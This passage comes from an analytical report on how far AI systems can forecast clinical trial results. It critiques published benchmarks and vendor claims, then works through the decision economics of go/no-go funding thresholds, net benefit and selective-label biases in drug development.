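| Logistic regression | 70.6% | 58.6% | 67.2% | 73.1% |
| Random forest | 71.5% | 63.8% | 66.5% | 61.6% |
| Small neural network | 72.3% | 57.9% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| o3-mini | 70.2% | 68.3% | 59.5% | 71.9% |
| GPT-5 | 77.6% | 71.2% | 58.2% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.2% | 68.9% | 57.9% | 73.7% |

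The first three methods are simple models that the organisers trained on older trials. On the summer questions, logistic regression nearly matched GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on superiority, and all three simple models beat both language models on endpoints. On the winter questions, the language models did better, though Claude's training data could have included those outcomes.

The endpoint scores are imprecise. Only 37 of the 146 summer endpoint questions had the answer "no", so a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 9 points, and more if several questions come from the same trial. The superiority scores are based on 662 questions in summer and 470 in winter. On these questions, logistic regression was the best of seven simple methods in summer but among the worst in winter, so nobody could have known beforehand to choose it. The language models performed more consistently between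 summer and winter.

A third type of question asks which of two treatments did significantly worse, if either. In summer there were 49 of these questions, and the answer to 46 was "no difference". One of the three possible answers was correct only once, so that one question determined a third of the balanced accuracy. o3-mini scored 93% on this type when it could search the web, but there were too few questions to support a conclusion.

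Extra information helped a little. When the organisers gave the models results from about 15 similar past trials, Claude's score on the summer endpoint questions rose from 57.9% to 62.7%. Letting o3-mini search the web cost more than $1,000 and gave mixed results. In one case it found useful evidence in a patient's blog about taking part in a similar trial. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, found a closely related trial but missed that the new trial was enrolling exactly the patients the earlier one had excluded.

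The organisers also tested two of the simple models and found that the most important inputs were the details of the endpoint, the comparison treatment, the disease and the eligibility criteria. The drug was not among them, which fits Koyun's finding that a model trained on registry data predicted no better when its inputs included the drug.

A drug company can't use these scores in a valuation. Only 34% of the summer questions were about primary outcomes. The answer was "yes" for 60% of the superiority questions and 75% of the endpoint questions, partly because only trials with reported results count. The organisers asked the language models for probabilities but scored only the answer each model gave the highest probability. Adding a Brier score would take almost no work and would measure how accurate the probabilities are.

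GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger models. The 2025 scores are therefore a baseline for the live challenges, not an estimate of what current models can do.

### Insilico's 79%

Insilico Medicine, an AI drug discovery company, reported in 2023 that its system inClinico had predicted the outcomes of clinical trials with 79% accuracy. In *New AI tool InClinico predicts clinical trial outcomes with 79% accuracy* (Buntz, 2023), the company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that the validation used 17 trials whose Phase 2 results were public by August 2022.

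An accuracy of 79% isn't possible with 17 trials, because 13 correct forecasts would be 76% and 14 would be 82%. Eleven correct forecasts out of 14 is 79%, so Insilico may have left three trials out of the calculation, perhaps because their results were unclear. Zhavoronkov didn't say how many forecasts were correct.

The exact count makes little difference to how convincing the record is. Zhavoronkov put the Phase 2 failure rate at around 60%. If that rate applied to these trials, a forecaster who always predicted failure would get at least 13 out of 17 right about 13% of the time, and at least 11 out of 14 about 12% of the time.

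The definition of success is a bigger problem, because its parts can conflict. Zhavoronkov listed three factors: whether the efficacy and safety results were statistically and clinically significant, whether the company moved the drug to Phase 3, and whether its share price rose on the news. A drug might meet its endpoint and advance to Phase 3 while the shares fall because investors had hoped for a larger effect. Unless Insilico decided beforehand how to combine the factors, whoever scored the forecasts could choose whether to count such a drug as a success. The model was trained to predict only the move to Phase 3.

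The 79% figure also applies to a narrow group of drugs. Zhavoronkov said that inClinico could handle only first-in-class targeted small molecules given on their own, and estimated that 20–25% of trials were predictable "with meaningful accuracy". A system that forecasts only a minority of trials can still be useful, as long as the company decides which trials to skip before it sees the results.

A second figure, an AUC of 0.88, came from a different test. Clinical Research News' *AI-Powered inClinico Aims To Solve The Phase 2-To-3 Transition Problem* (2023) attributes it to prospective validation, but Insilico's own announcement called the test "quasi-prospective". The term usually means that developers train a model on older trials and test it on newer ones that already have results. Such a test is a backtest split by date, so information about the results can still leak into the forecasts.

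Insilico also reported a 35% return over nine months from a virtual share portfolio based on the forecasts. One or two large price jumps can produce a return like that, so it is weak evidence that the probabilities were accurate.

### BioinvestGPT's forecasts for Reuters

BioinvestGPT's record is more credible as an advance test because Reuters held the forecasts from July 2026, before the results came out. By Beasley's count, five of the first six were correct. BioinvestGPT correctly predicted that Novartis's muscular dystrophy drug del-desiran and the first trial of Novo Nordisk's heart drug ziltivekimab would fail, that two vaccines would succeed, and that the heart drug Wainua would show a weak benefit. It wrongly predicted success for Novartis's pelacarsen, which lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol carrier.

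The October article added new forecasts that anyone can now check. One was that both Phase 3 trials of Biogen's litifilimab in systemic lupus, the most common form of the disease, would fail. *Litifilimab Meets Primary End Point in CLE, Misses in SLE* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 3 December that both had failed. BioinvestGPT has therefore been right about six of seven programmes. Counting the two lupus trials separately, for a score of seven out of eight, would exaggerate the evidence because they tested the same drug and had identical designs.

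Someone flipping a coin would get at least five of six right with probability

(6 + 1)/2⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 11%

and at least six of seven with probability 8/128, or about 6%. The record is better than most coin-flippers would manage, but it is too short to show much. The 95% interval for a forecaster who gets six of seven right runs from a true accuracy of 42% to one of almost 100%. Twenty forecasts would be more informative, since a coin-flipper gets 15 or more right only 2% of the time. Even then, a forecaster with a true accuracy of 75% would reach 15 only 62% of the time.

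The right comparison is with a base rate, which a company could have used, rather than with a coin toss. The closest published figure is the 57.8% chance that a Phase 3 programme reaches an application for approval, which is not the same as meeting an endpoint. Giving each of the first six trials a 57.8% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.26 or 0.28, depending on whether Wainua counts as a success. BioinvestGPT's score is clearly better, at 0.17, if its predictions count as 0% or 100%. One more miss would have raised it to 0.33, which is worse than the base rate's score.

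A base rate specific to lupus would have done better, and would also have pointed to failure, because so few biologic drugs have won approval for the disease. BioinvestGPT's stated reason was that the drug was "suboptimal" for the patients in the trials. Biogen reported that both doses did slightly but not significantly better than placebo, and that more patients on placebo improved than had done so in Phase 2. These findings neither confirm nor rule out BioinvestGPT's explanation.

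Litifilimab also shows how a correct forecast could lead to a bad decision. Campbell reported that, on the same day, the drug met its primary endpoint in a trial of 455 patients with cutaneous lupus, which affects the skin. BioinvestGPT's published forecast covered only systemic lupus. A company that had applied that forecast to the drug as a whole might have stopped both programmes.

The del-desiran forecast was the most impressive because it seems to have contradicted investors. The drug was one of Novartis's main hopes for treating myotonic dystrophy type 1, an inherited disease that wastes the muscles. According to the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 (*突然闪崩，暴跌超13%，美股巨头遭遇重大挫败*, 2026), Novartis acquired it in 2025 by buying Avidity Biosciences for $12 billion, and analysts at Jefferies wrote that its Phase 3 trial, HARBOR, needed to succeed to justify the price. HARBOR, which was meant to treat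 about 150 patients for 54 weeks, missed its primary endpoint in September.

The fall in Novartis's share price on the news implies that investors had given the trial roughly a 50% to 69% chance of success. Because the trial failed, a forecast in that range has a squared error of 0.25 to 0.48. BioinvestGPT would have done better with any probability below 50%, but the Reuters account doesn't give one. Reuters describes the forecast as an "insignificant clinical benefit", which could have seemed correct even if the drug had met its endpoint by a small margin.

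Press coverage may make the market look more confident than it was. KSL says that del-desiran was "expected to be a winner" and cites the chief executive's forecast of $5 billion in peak annual sales. A peak sales forecast usually assumes that the drug reaches the market, so someone can believe the forecast and still think that the drug will probably fail. Analysts who expected pelacarsen to sell $3 billion to $6 billion a year, for example, were describing what would happen if its trial succeeded.

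BioinvestGPT's forecast for pelacarsen was wrong, and a later analysis led co-founder Bragi Lovetrue to say that "we got the mechanism wrong". The simulation had ignored inherited differences in the size of the lipoprotein. Correcting this may improve the system, but its record up to that point reflects the accuracy of the uncorrected version.

Nobody outside the company can tell how the trials were chosen. BioinvestGPT has made predictions for "a wide range of trials", and Reuters received only some of them. If the company picked the ones it was most confident about, its accuracy on a typical drug is probably lower. The October article also contains forecasts of failure for two Phase 2 trials of Takeda's zasocitinib, in Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, with results expected by the end of 2026. These forecasts are useful because the company can't withdraw them.

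None of these forecasts was made in time to inform the decision that mattered most to Novartis, which was whether to buy Avidity. By July 2026 Novartis had already bought the company, and HARBOR was close to reporting results. A forecast made before the purchase would have been based on less information about similar drugs and might have been different.

### What general forecasting contests add

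Public contests provide much longer records than any vendor of trial forecasts. Their questions cover politics, economics, technology and other subjects, and AI systems have improved quickly at them. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas they had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

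These contests meet most of the conditions for a credible record. The organisers choose the questions, the forecasts have dates, and all participants are scored by the same rules. The contests are good evidence that AI systems can turn scattered information into sensible probabilities. Some of that skill should carry over to clinical trials, particularly the habits of starting from a base rate and avoiding extreme forecasts without strong evidence.

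Forecasters can answer many forecasting contest questions by following the news, but a blinded trial produces very little news about its result. The most informative evidence is often a company's unpublished Phase 2 data, which no public contest can give participants. A bot that is very good at noticing when a bill has stalled in parliament has no equivalent signal for a drug until the sponsor announces the trial result.

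Professional forecasters are also a different standard from trial specialists, and a tie between AI and forecasters on general questions doesn't show how well either would predict trial results. Trial specialists may be easy to match, since the oncologists in one study ranked trials hardly better than chance, though specialists in another did considerably better.

The direct evidence on trials is less encouraging than the contests, but much of it is older. The *CT Open* scores come from models released in 2025, when bots were only beginning to close the gap with professionals. The newer GPT-5.5 had an AUC of only 0.65 on Fezzi's cancer trials from after its training cutoff, but it was predicting completion rather than primary endpoints. The latest models could plausibly forecast primary endpoints much better than either result suggests. A strong score in a live *CT Open* round would be much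 better evidence of this than another tie on general questions.

A contest question opened in May can close by August, while a Phase 3 trial that starts today may not report for several years. By then the vendor will have replaced the model, and the test will apply to a system that nobody uses. Forecasting trials that are about to report avoids most of the wait, but the forecaster may have information that a company could not have had when deciding whether to start the trial, such as the failure of a rival drug with the same target.

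A large drug company could run its own advance test on trials that are already under way. It could give the AI system its unpublished data, record a probability for every trial before unblinding, and later score those forecasts alongside its staff's forecasts for the same trials. According to Muscara and Noll, 46 of the cancer trials that Merck & Co completed in 2025 had a clear positive or negative result. At that rate, a company could collect more than 90 scored forecasts in two or three years. That would be too few to check calibration separately by phase or disease, but far more than any vendor has published.

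## When a forecast is good enough to change a decision

A company can lose money by acting on forecasts that have a long record of beating the base rate, because the Brier score and AUC don't account for the cost of each kind of mistake. Van Calster and colleagues warn that good discrimination and calibration don't establish that a model is fit to guide decisions, and say that no AUC is high enough by itself to make a model useful. A model's usefulness depends on the cost of the next trial, the value of a successful drug, and what the company would have done without the forecast.

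### The funding threshold

Let *C* be the cost of the next trial, *V* the programme's value if the trial succeeds, and *p* the probability of success. On average, funding the trial is worth *pV* − *C* and stopping is worth nothing, so the company should proceed if

p > C/V

Hampson and colleagues use essentially the same formula for a programme's expected value. If a drug would be worth $1 billion after a successful trial, a $300 million trial has a break-even probability of success of 30%. Money the company has already spent doesn't change this threshold.

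*V* has to account for everything that happens after the trial. For the invented drug, passing the $40 million Phase 2 trial is worth $300 million after including the cost and risk of Phase 3, so the break-even probability is 40/300, or about 13%.

A limited budget raises the threshold. If funding the $300 million trial means dropping another programme with an expected value of $200 million, the drug has to earn back $500 million on average, and the threshold rises from 30% to 50%.

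Some companies' statisticians use a fixed threshold instead. *Implementation and pratical aspects of quantitative decision-making in clinical drug development* (2022) describes a rule that allows a "go" after Phase 2 only if the predicted chance of a successful Phase 3 is above 70%. That threshold makes financial sense when success is worth about 1.4 times the cost of the trial. For the $1,000 million drug, the rule would stop a programme with a 50% chance of success, which is worth $200 million on average. A high threshold may be a way to compensate for optimistic probabilities, but correcting the probabilities would be better, because the right threshold depends on the cost of the trial and the value of the drug.

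The threshold is only as reliable as the sales forecast behind *V*. If the drug could be worth anywhere from $600 million to $3 billion, the threshold could be anywhere from 50% down to 10%. Doctors have the same difficulty setting thresholds. Van Calster and colleagues cite doctors whose thresholds for advanced ovarian surgery range from 5% to 40%.

### Net benefit

A false go, which means funding a programme that then fails, costs the company the $300 million trial. A false stop, which means ending a programme that would have succeeded, costs it $1,000 million − $300 million = $700 million. Net benefit, a measure from research on clinical prediction, puts both on one scale. For *n* programmes and a threshold of *t*,

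Net benefit = (successes funded)/n − (failures funded)/n × t/(1 − t)

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare net benefit to the net profit of a trader who buys in one currency and sells in another. Here the exchange rate is t/(1 − t), which converts failures into successes. At a threshold of 30% the rate is 3/7, so seven failures cancel out three successes. Multiplying net benefit by n(V − C) converts it to money.

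In an invented portfolio, 100 programmes are ready for Phase 3 and 50 of them would succeed. Each trial costs $300 million and each success is worth $1,000 million.

| Policy | Successes funded | Failures funded | Decisions that were right | Net benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund all | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.286 | $20.0 billion |
| Forecast passes 80% of successes, stops 60% of failures | 40 | 20 | 70% | 0.314 | $22.0 billion |
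| Forecast passes 70% of successes, stops 60% of failures | 35 | 20 | 65% | 0.264 | $18.5 billion |
| Forecast passes 94% of successes, stops 30% of failures | 47 | 35 | 62% | 0.320 | $22.4 billion |

Using the forecast that is right 65% of the time loses $1.5 billion compared with using no forecast. The most valuable of the three forecasts is right only 62% of the time, but it leads to very few false stops.

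Stopping 30 of the 50 trials that would fail, or 60%, saves $9.0 billion. Stopping a trial that would have succeeded loses $0.7 billion, so the savings cover just under 13 such errors. To break even, the forecast therefore has to pass at least 37.1 of the 50 trials that would succeed, or about 74%.

A simpler test comes from *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026), which proves that following a model beats acting on every case only if the success rate among the cases it rejects is below the threshold. With the forecast that passes 80% of successes, the company stops 40 programmes, of which 10 would have succeeded. That is 25%, below the 30% threshold. With the forecast that passes 70%, it stops 45 programmes, of which 15 would have succeeded. That is 33%, so the company would do better to fund every programme than to follow this forecast.

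### The same forecast at different thresholds

Decision-curve analysis repeats the net benefit calculation over a range of thresholds and compares the model with acting on every case and acting on none. The next table makes the same comparison in money for two of the forecasts, varying the value of a success.

| Value of a success | Threshold | Fund all | Passes 80% of successes | Passes 70% of successes |
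|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 75% | −$10.0 billion | −$2.0 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| $600 million | 50% | $0 | $6.0 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $1,000 million | 30% | $20.0 billion | $22.0 billion | $18.5 billion |
| $3,000 million | 10% | $120.0 billion | $102.0 billion | $88.5 billion |

The company should fund nothing if each success is worth $400 million, and everything if each is worth $3,000 million. In the second case, following the better forecast would cost it $18 billion. A system that gives probabilities avoids some of this loss, because the company can stop fewer programmes when the threshold is low. A vendor that supplies only "go" or "stop" has chosen a threshold for its customers, perhaps without knowing what their drugs are worth.

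In *J&J Go/No-Go*, Sierra, Potdar and colleagues describe a tool of this kind, built as a student project at Purdue University. It uses Phase 2 cancer data to recommend whether to proceed to Phase 3. The tool draws on 93 past trials and had an AUC of 0.799 and a Brier score of 0.184 on trials held out for testing. The students put the cost of a Phase 3 trial at $300 million to $2 billion, so the threshold for a drug worth $4 billion could range from 7.5% to 50%. They report neither a threshold based on costs nor a net benefit, so their results don't show whether following the recommendations would pay.

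The invented portfolio also has too few programmes to prove that a forecast is worth using. If 10 of 40 stopped programmes would have succeeded, the 95% interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 13% to 41%, which includes the 30% threshold. The company can learn those outcomes only by running the trials anyway.

Vickers and colleagues argue that this uncertainty matters little to the choice. In their example, someone who has to get home quickly should take the bus route with the shorter average time, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty. The bus argument is sound when the estimates are unbiased and the traveller can switch routes tomorrow. But a vendor's test results may well be biased in its favour, and restarting a cancelled programme is slow and expensive. A company therefore has good reason to want a clear margin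 before it stops programmes on the basis of a forecast.

### Errors near the threshold

A wrong probability costs money only if it changes the decision. Suppose a company funds a trial only when the forecast chance of success is at least 30%. If a programme's true chance is 90% and the forecast is 65%, the company still funds the trial despite the 25-point error. If the true chance is 50% and the forecast is 25%, an error of the same size leads the company to stop a programme worth $200 million.

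When the forecast and the true chance of success are on opposite sides of the threshold, the expected loss is the distance between the true chance and the threshold, multiplied by *V*. Stopping a programme with a true chance of 33% has an expected loss of only $30 million. A single wrong decision therefore loses little when the true chance is near the threshold, but a consistent bias can lead to the same mistake across many programmes. If a system forecasts 28% for 20 programmes whose true chance is 40%, the company stops all 20, for a total expected loss of $2.0 billion.

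*A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* confirms that net benefit is especially sensitive to miscalibration near the threshold. In its data, poor calibration in individual groups of patients lowered every model's net benefit but hardly changed the differences between models that were miscalibrated in similar ways. A company may therefore be able to tell which of two vendors' models is better, but not whether either is good enough to use.

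Hoessly explains that underestimating the chance of success does the most harm when the decision threshold is below the average success rate, while overestimating it does the most harm when the threshold is above that rate. The invented portfolio has a threshold of 30% and a success rate of 50%, so forecasts that are too low are more harmful there than forecasts that are too high.

Recalibration can recover much of the value lost to miscalibration. In *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma*, a study of a model that predicts a chemical marker in brain tumours, Platt scaling raised net benefit from 0.143 to 0.264 at the same threshold. The model was better than treating everyone even before the correction. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues warn in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that a miscalibrated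 model can beat both treating everyone and treating no one, yet still provide much less net benefit than it could.

### What the forecast adds to the team's judgement

Few companies fund every programme that reaches Phase 3, so comparing a forecast with a policy of funding them all is usually too easy a test. Doane's minimum requirement for a forecasting model is that it beats the industry success rate for each phase (48.2%, 29.0% and 50.5% in neuroscience). A project team that has seen the drug's unpublished Phase 2 data already has more information than those rates provide. Hoessly says more generally that a new model should be compared with any model already in use.

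Suppose the company's committee, working alone, passes 80% of the successes in the invented portfolio and stops 60% of the failures. The company then buys an AI system that has the same record but makes errors independently of the committee.

| Rule | Successes funded | Failures funded | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the committee alone | 40 | 20 | $22.0 billion |
| Fund only if both favour it | 32 | 8 | $20.0 billion |
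| Stop only if both oppose it | 48 | 32 | $24.0 billion |

Giving the AI system a veto removes all the value the committee adds and leaves the company no better off than if it had funded every programme. The committee and the system disagree about 40 programmes, of which 16 would succeed. This 40% success rate is above the threshold, so the company should fund them. When both oppose a programme, the success rate is only 10%.

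If the AI system reads the same evidence as the committee and makes the same mistakes, the value stays at $22.0 billion under every rule. The company can't tell from a high score alone whether this is the case. To find out, it has to record the committee's probabilities before anyone at the company sees the AI forecast, then check whether the forecast still separates successes from failures among programmes the committee rated about equally.

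### Ordering a list, redesigning a trial and stopping a programme

A forecast can be good enough for one use and not for another. A company needs only a ranking to choose which ten programmes its experts should review first. A mistake wastes some of the experts' time.

A forecast used to redesign a trial needs to be right about the difference between the designs. *Awareness and use of quantitative decision-making methods in pharmaceutical development* (Thömmes, Sailer and colleagues, 2022) describes a cardiovascular trial whose team considered enrolling more patients after promising outside data appeared. The team elicited probabilities from experts and calculated that a larger trial with an early check for futility would raise the assurance, or chance of showing superiority, from 31% to 40%. A trial that passed the check would have an 80% chance. Those figures imply that the trial would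 stop at the check about half the time. If the experts were too optimistic about the drug, both 31% and 40% would be too high, but the new design could still be the better one.

A decision to stop a programme depends much more on the probability itself, which has to be on the correct side of a threshold that is also uncertain. The forecast also has to contain something the team doesn't already know. There is a parallel in intensive care, where researchers tested a model that predicts which neurological patients will die in hospital (*Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*). The model ranked patients usefully and its calibration was acceptable, yet nearly 70% of those it classed as high-risk survived. The researchers say doctors should not use the high-risk cut-off to limit or withdraw treatment.

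### Buying more evidence

A company with a doubtful programme can also pay to learn more. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the expected value of perfect information as the expected gain from removing all uncertainty before deciding, and the expected value of sample information as the expected gain from collecting a particular dataset.

With perfect information, the company would fund only the 50 successes, for $35.0 billion. That is $15.0 billion more than funding everything, or $150 million per programme, so no test of these programmes can be worth more than that on average. The limit for a single programme depends on its starting probability of success. It is $30 million at 90%, $35 million at 5% and $210 million at the 30% threshold. When a forecast is close to the threshold, the company therefore has more reason to gather evidence than to stop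 the programme.

Suppose a larger Phase 2 trial costs an extra $40 million per programme and would pass 90% of the eventual successes and stop 70% of the failures. Running it for all 100 programmes raises the portfolio's value to $27.0 billion, or $23.0 billion after paying for the trials. Alternatively, the company could use the forecast that passes 80% of successes, fund the 60 programmes that pass, and run the larger Phase 2 only for the other 40. Nine successes and nine failures from those 40 would go on to Phase 3. These 18 programmes add $3.6 billion and the extra trials cost $1.6 billion, so the portfolio is worth $24.0 billion after paying for the trials. This assumes that the trial's errors are independent of the forecast's, and it ignores sales lost through delay.

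A larger Phase 2 also helps the company design Phase 3, because its estimate of the drug's effect is less inflated by luck. *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs* (Erdmann, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020) uses a formula in which the number of events a Phase 3 trial needs (deaths, for example) is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If the estimate is 25% too high, a trial planned for 90% power will have only 64% of the events it needs, and its power will be about 74%.

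Erdmann and colleagues cite advice that Phase 2 should be at least two-thirds the size of the ideal Phase 3 trial. In practice the ratio averages about a quarter. A company that stops after a large Phase 2 has spent more than it needed to, so their simulations jointly optimise the size of Phase 2, the rule for continuing, and the discount applied to the Phase 2 result. Discounting the result generally gave better programmes, but no single design was best for every drug.

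A company can also gather evidence in stages. *A Seamless Phase II/III Design with Dose Optimization for Oncology Drug Development* (2024) sets two cut-offs at an interim analysis. The trial stops if the result is below the lower cut-off, expands into Phase 3 if it is above the upper one, and continues Phase 2 as planned if it is in between. A company could use an AI forecast in the same way, collecting more data when the forecast falls in an uncertain middle range.

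### Companies that acted on a probability

Published cases show that calculated probabilities do change decisions. They say much less about whether the decisions improved.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Concept and application of the probability of pharmacological success (PoPS)*, report four cases from GSK. PoPS is the chance that enough patients get an adequate drug effect while few exceed a safety limit, which is a much earlier hurdle than a successful Phase 3. In one case, simulations of 1,000 trials gave two compounds for a neurodegenerative disease PoPS values of 61% and 21%, and GSK chose the compound with the higher value. In another, an antibiotic had a negligible chance of matching an effective drug of the same class, and GSK lowered its funding priority. A high PoPS also led GSK to start human tests of an antibody ahead of schedule.

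The large gap between the two compounds is partly due to the definition of success, which required at least 80% of simulated patients to benefit. At the best doses, the median was 87% for one compound and 79% for the other. In the remaining case, a heart drug, the probability rose from about 60% to at least 90% after experts decided that safety findings in rats and dogs were unlikely to apply to people. That judgement may have been right, but the result depended heavily on it. None of the four cases has a comparison group, and Chen and colleagues leave it to future work to find out how many high-probability compounds eventually succeed. An earlier GSK paper, *Quantifying the probability of pharmacological success to inform compound progression decisions*, acknowledges that the choices were easy because the differences were clear, and that a moderate probability would still require a business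 judgement.

Evidence on financial returns comes mostly from simulations. Wiklund (2019) simulated an anonymised cancer programme 10,000 times in *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development*. The team had planned to continue only if at least eight of 40 patients responded. Lowering this threshold to five raised the programme's expected value by about 13%, because the stricter rule stopped too many good drugs. The best size for the later randomised trial was 220 patients per group, compared with the planned 300. Wiklund works for Captario, which makes the simulation software, and the gains have been shown only in simulation.

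Thömmes and colleagues cite another model, in which planning the Phase 3 budget across the whole portfolio, with future candidates in mind, almost doubled the return compared with optimising each drug separately. In *The Health of Nations Fund*, a simulation of a $12.5 billion drug investment fund, the average annual return on equity was 12.0%, falling to 10.3% when every phase's success probability was a tenth lower. An investor who overestimated success rates by that much would earn less than expected, but the simulation doesn't show that a forecaster could have prevented the error.

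*Six decades of evidence* notes that AstraZeneca's success rate rose from 4% to 19% after the company reformed how it chooses and develops drugs. But AstraZeneca changed its targets, biomarkers, patient selection and safety testing together, so nobody can say how much any one change contributed, and the paper doesn't mention AI forecasts among them.

### Costs that company value leaves out

The $300 million cost of a false go doesn't include the harm to patients. If each trial in the invented portfolio enrols 600 people, funding every trial puts 30,000 people in trials that fail. Following the forecast that passes 80% of successes reduces that to 12,000. Some of these patients give up time and endure side effects for nothing, and others may be worse off than if they had stayed on standard treatment. *Opportunities and challenges of implementing Pharmacogenomics in cancer drug development*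 notes that some cancer drugs with solid Phase 2 results prove harmful in Phase 3.

The same forecast also stops ten drugs that work. A company counts only the revenue it loses, although patients may value a drug at far more than its price. Suppose each successful drug is worth another $1,000 million to patients beyond what the company earns. The threshold for society is then 15%. Funding everything is worth $70.0 billion to society, and following the forecast is worth $62.0 billion. The forecast therefore leaves society $8.0 billion worse off overall, even though the company gains $2.0 billion. Harm to participants would have to be valued at about $267 million per failed trial to reverse that result.

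But society's threshold is higher than the company's if a new drug would mostly take sales from an equally good one, because the company's revenue then overstates what patients gain. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* shows how a sponsor could choose a trial's size by its value to a health system. A public funder could set its go/no-go threshold in the same way. It might reasonably continue developing a drug for an untreated disease when a company with the same forecast would stop.

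## How errors can build up without being seen

A company can check a forecast only if it decides to run the trial. It finds out that it was wrong to go ahead when a trial fails, but it never finds out that it was wrong to stop a drug that would have succeeded. Forecasts can therefore get worse for years while the results of the trials that do run look fine. This can happen in at least five ways. Some have been documented in drug development, while the evidence for others comes from different fields.

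### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers call the missing results the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the recorded outcome that a model learns from. The usual example is bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never finds out how that person would have behaved if released. Medicine has an older version called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients get the definitive test.

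The reasoning in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) implies that a model trained only on funded programmes estimates how often drugs succeed among those that people already considered promising. That is a narrower question than the one the company is asking.

The missing outcomes also make corrections one-sided. In an invented example, 40% of programmes would succeed in each of two disease areas. An AI system forecasts 60% for every programme in the first area and 20% for every programme in the second, and the company funds anything above 30%. It funds the whole first area, discovers that the forecasts were 20 points too high, and corrects them to 40%. It stops everything in the second area, so it never discovers that those forecasts were 20 points too low, and it leaves them at 20%. The average forecast across the two areas was right before the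 correction and is 10 points too low after it.

*The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development* (Burt, Button and colleagues, 2017) describes the same asymmetry in ordinary drug development. Drugs that pass an early trial face larger trials that can expose a mistake, while companies usually drop drugs that fail and never test them again. The loss can extend beyond one drug. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, found that novel drug candidates generate more knowledge that others can use. Forecasting models also perform worst on novel drugs.

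The antibiotic daptomycin succeeded after its first developer had stopped work on it. Eli Lilly discovered it in the early 1980s and ended its trials because the gap between an effective dose and a harmful one seemed too small, according to *Antibiotic Discovery*. High doses had damaged patients' muscles. Cubist Pharmaceuticals licensed the drug in 1997 and changed the dosing, and the FDA approved it in 2003, as *More Than a Pore* and *Safety and Efficacy of Daptomycin in Neonates with Coagulase-Negative Staphylococci* report. Lilly's decision was a false stop only if its own trials would have succeeded. They might well have failed with the original dosing, in which case a forecast of failure would have been right about Lilly's trials but wrong about the drug.

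### Retraining on the model's own decisions

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such forecasts performative. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will die. If doctors treat a patient less intensively because the model predicts a high risk, the patient becomes more likely to die, and a death then appears to confirm the forecast.

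A low forecast can make a drug trial more likely to fail. In the invented Phase 3 trial described earlier, 336 patients per group gave a 90% chance of detecting a true benefit of 5 points. If the company enrols only 168 per group because of a low forecast, that chance falls to 63%. Experienced hospitals could also choose a different trial because of the forecast, which would slow recruitment.

Retraining can then make the error permanent. Suppose a company has 100 programmes of a type that succeeds half the time. A model with no skill leads the company to stop 50 of them, and 25 of the other 50 succeed. If the model's developers label every stopped programme a failure, they record 25 successes out of 100. The next version uses 25% as its base rate, which is below the company's 30% threshold, so the company stops nearly all programmes of this type. The recorded success rate falls almost to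 zero, and the model looks well calibrated.

Leaving the stopped programmes out of the training data biases the model in the opposite direction. In the invented portfolio of 100 programmes, the company funded the 60 that passed the forecast, and 67% of those succeeded, although only 50% of the 100 would have succeeded if all had been funded. A model retrained on the 60 would be too optimistic about the next unscreened batch.

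The evidence that retraining does harm comes from outside drug development. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites research, particularly relevant to healthcare, in which routine updating made models worse once their forecasts affected outcomes. But the ingredients are already present in trial data. CTP-LLM's training labels and phase-transition statistics both count stops as failures, although many stops say little about the drug:

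- *Drug repurposing* describes a cancer drug, Thymitaq, that Agouron shelved because it was not sufficiently better than other treatments, although studies had shown that it was active.
- Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the drug company acquisitions they studied took place so that the buyer could end a competing project.
- In *Computational integration and meta-analysis of abandoned cardio-(vascular/renal/metabolic) therapeutics discontinued during clinical trials*, 52 of 92 discontinued drugs had no stated reason.

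AI systems may also learn trial designs from protocols whose results were never made public. *Phesi Highlights Disconnect Between Protocols and Outcomes, Warns of AI Repetition* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the data company Phesi could link fewer than a third of 600,000 protocols to public outcomes. Phesi sells the kind of data it says is missing, and an unreported trial may still have been well designed, so this finding is a reason for caution more than evidence of harm.

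### Choosing the highest forecasts

Suppose a company has 20 programmes, each with a true 50% chance of success, and its forecasts have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the 20 forecasts will be about 69% on average, because the largest of 20 such errors is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With five programmes the highest forecast would average 62%, and with 100 it would average 75%. If a trial costs $300 million and produces a drug worth $1,000 million if it succeeds, the company expects to gain $390 million from the top programme but gains only $200 million on average.

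Even when forecasts are unbiased, a company choosing between programmes tends to pick the one whose forecast error was most favourable. Smith and Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes.

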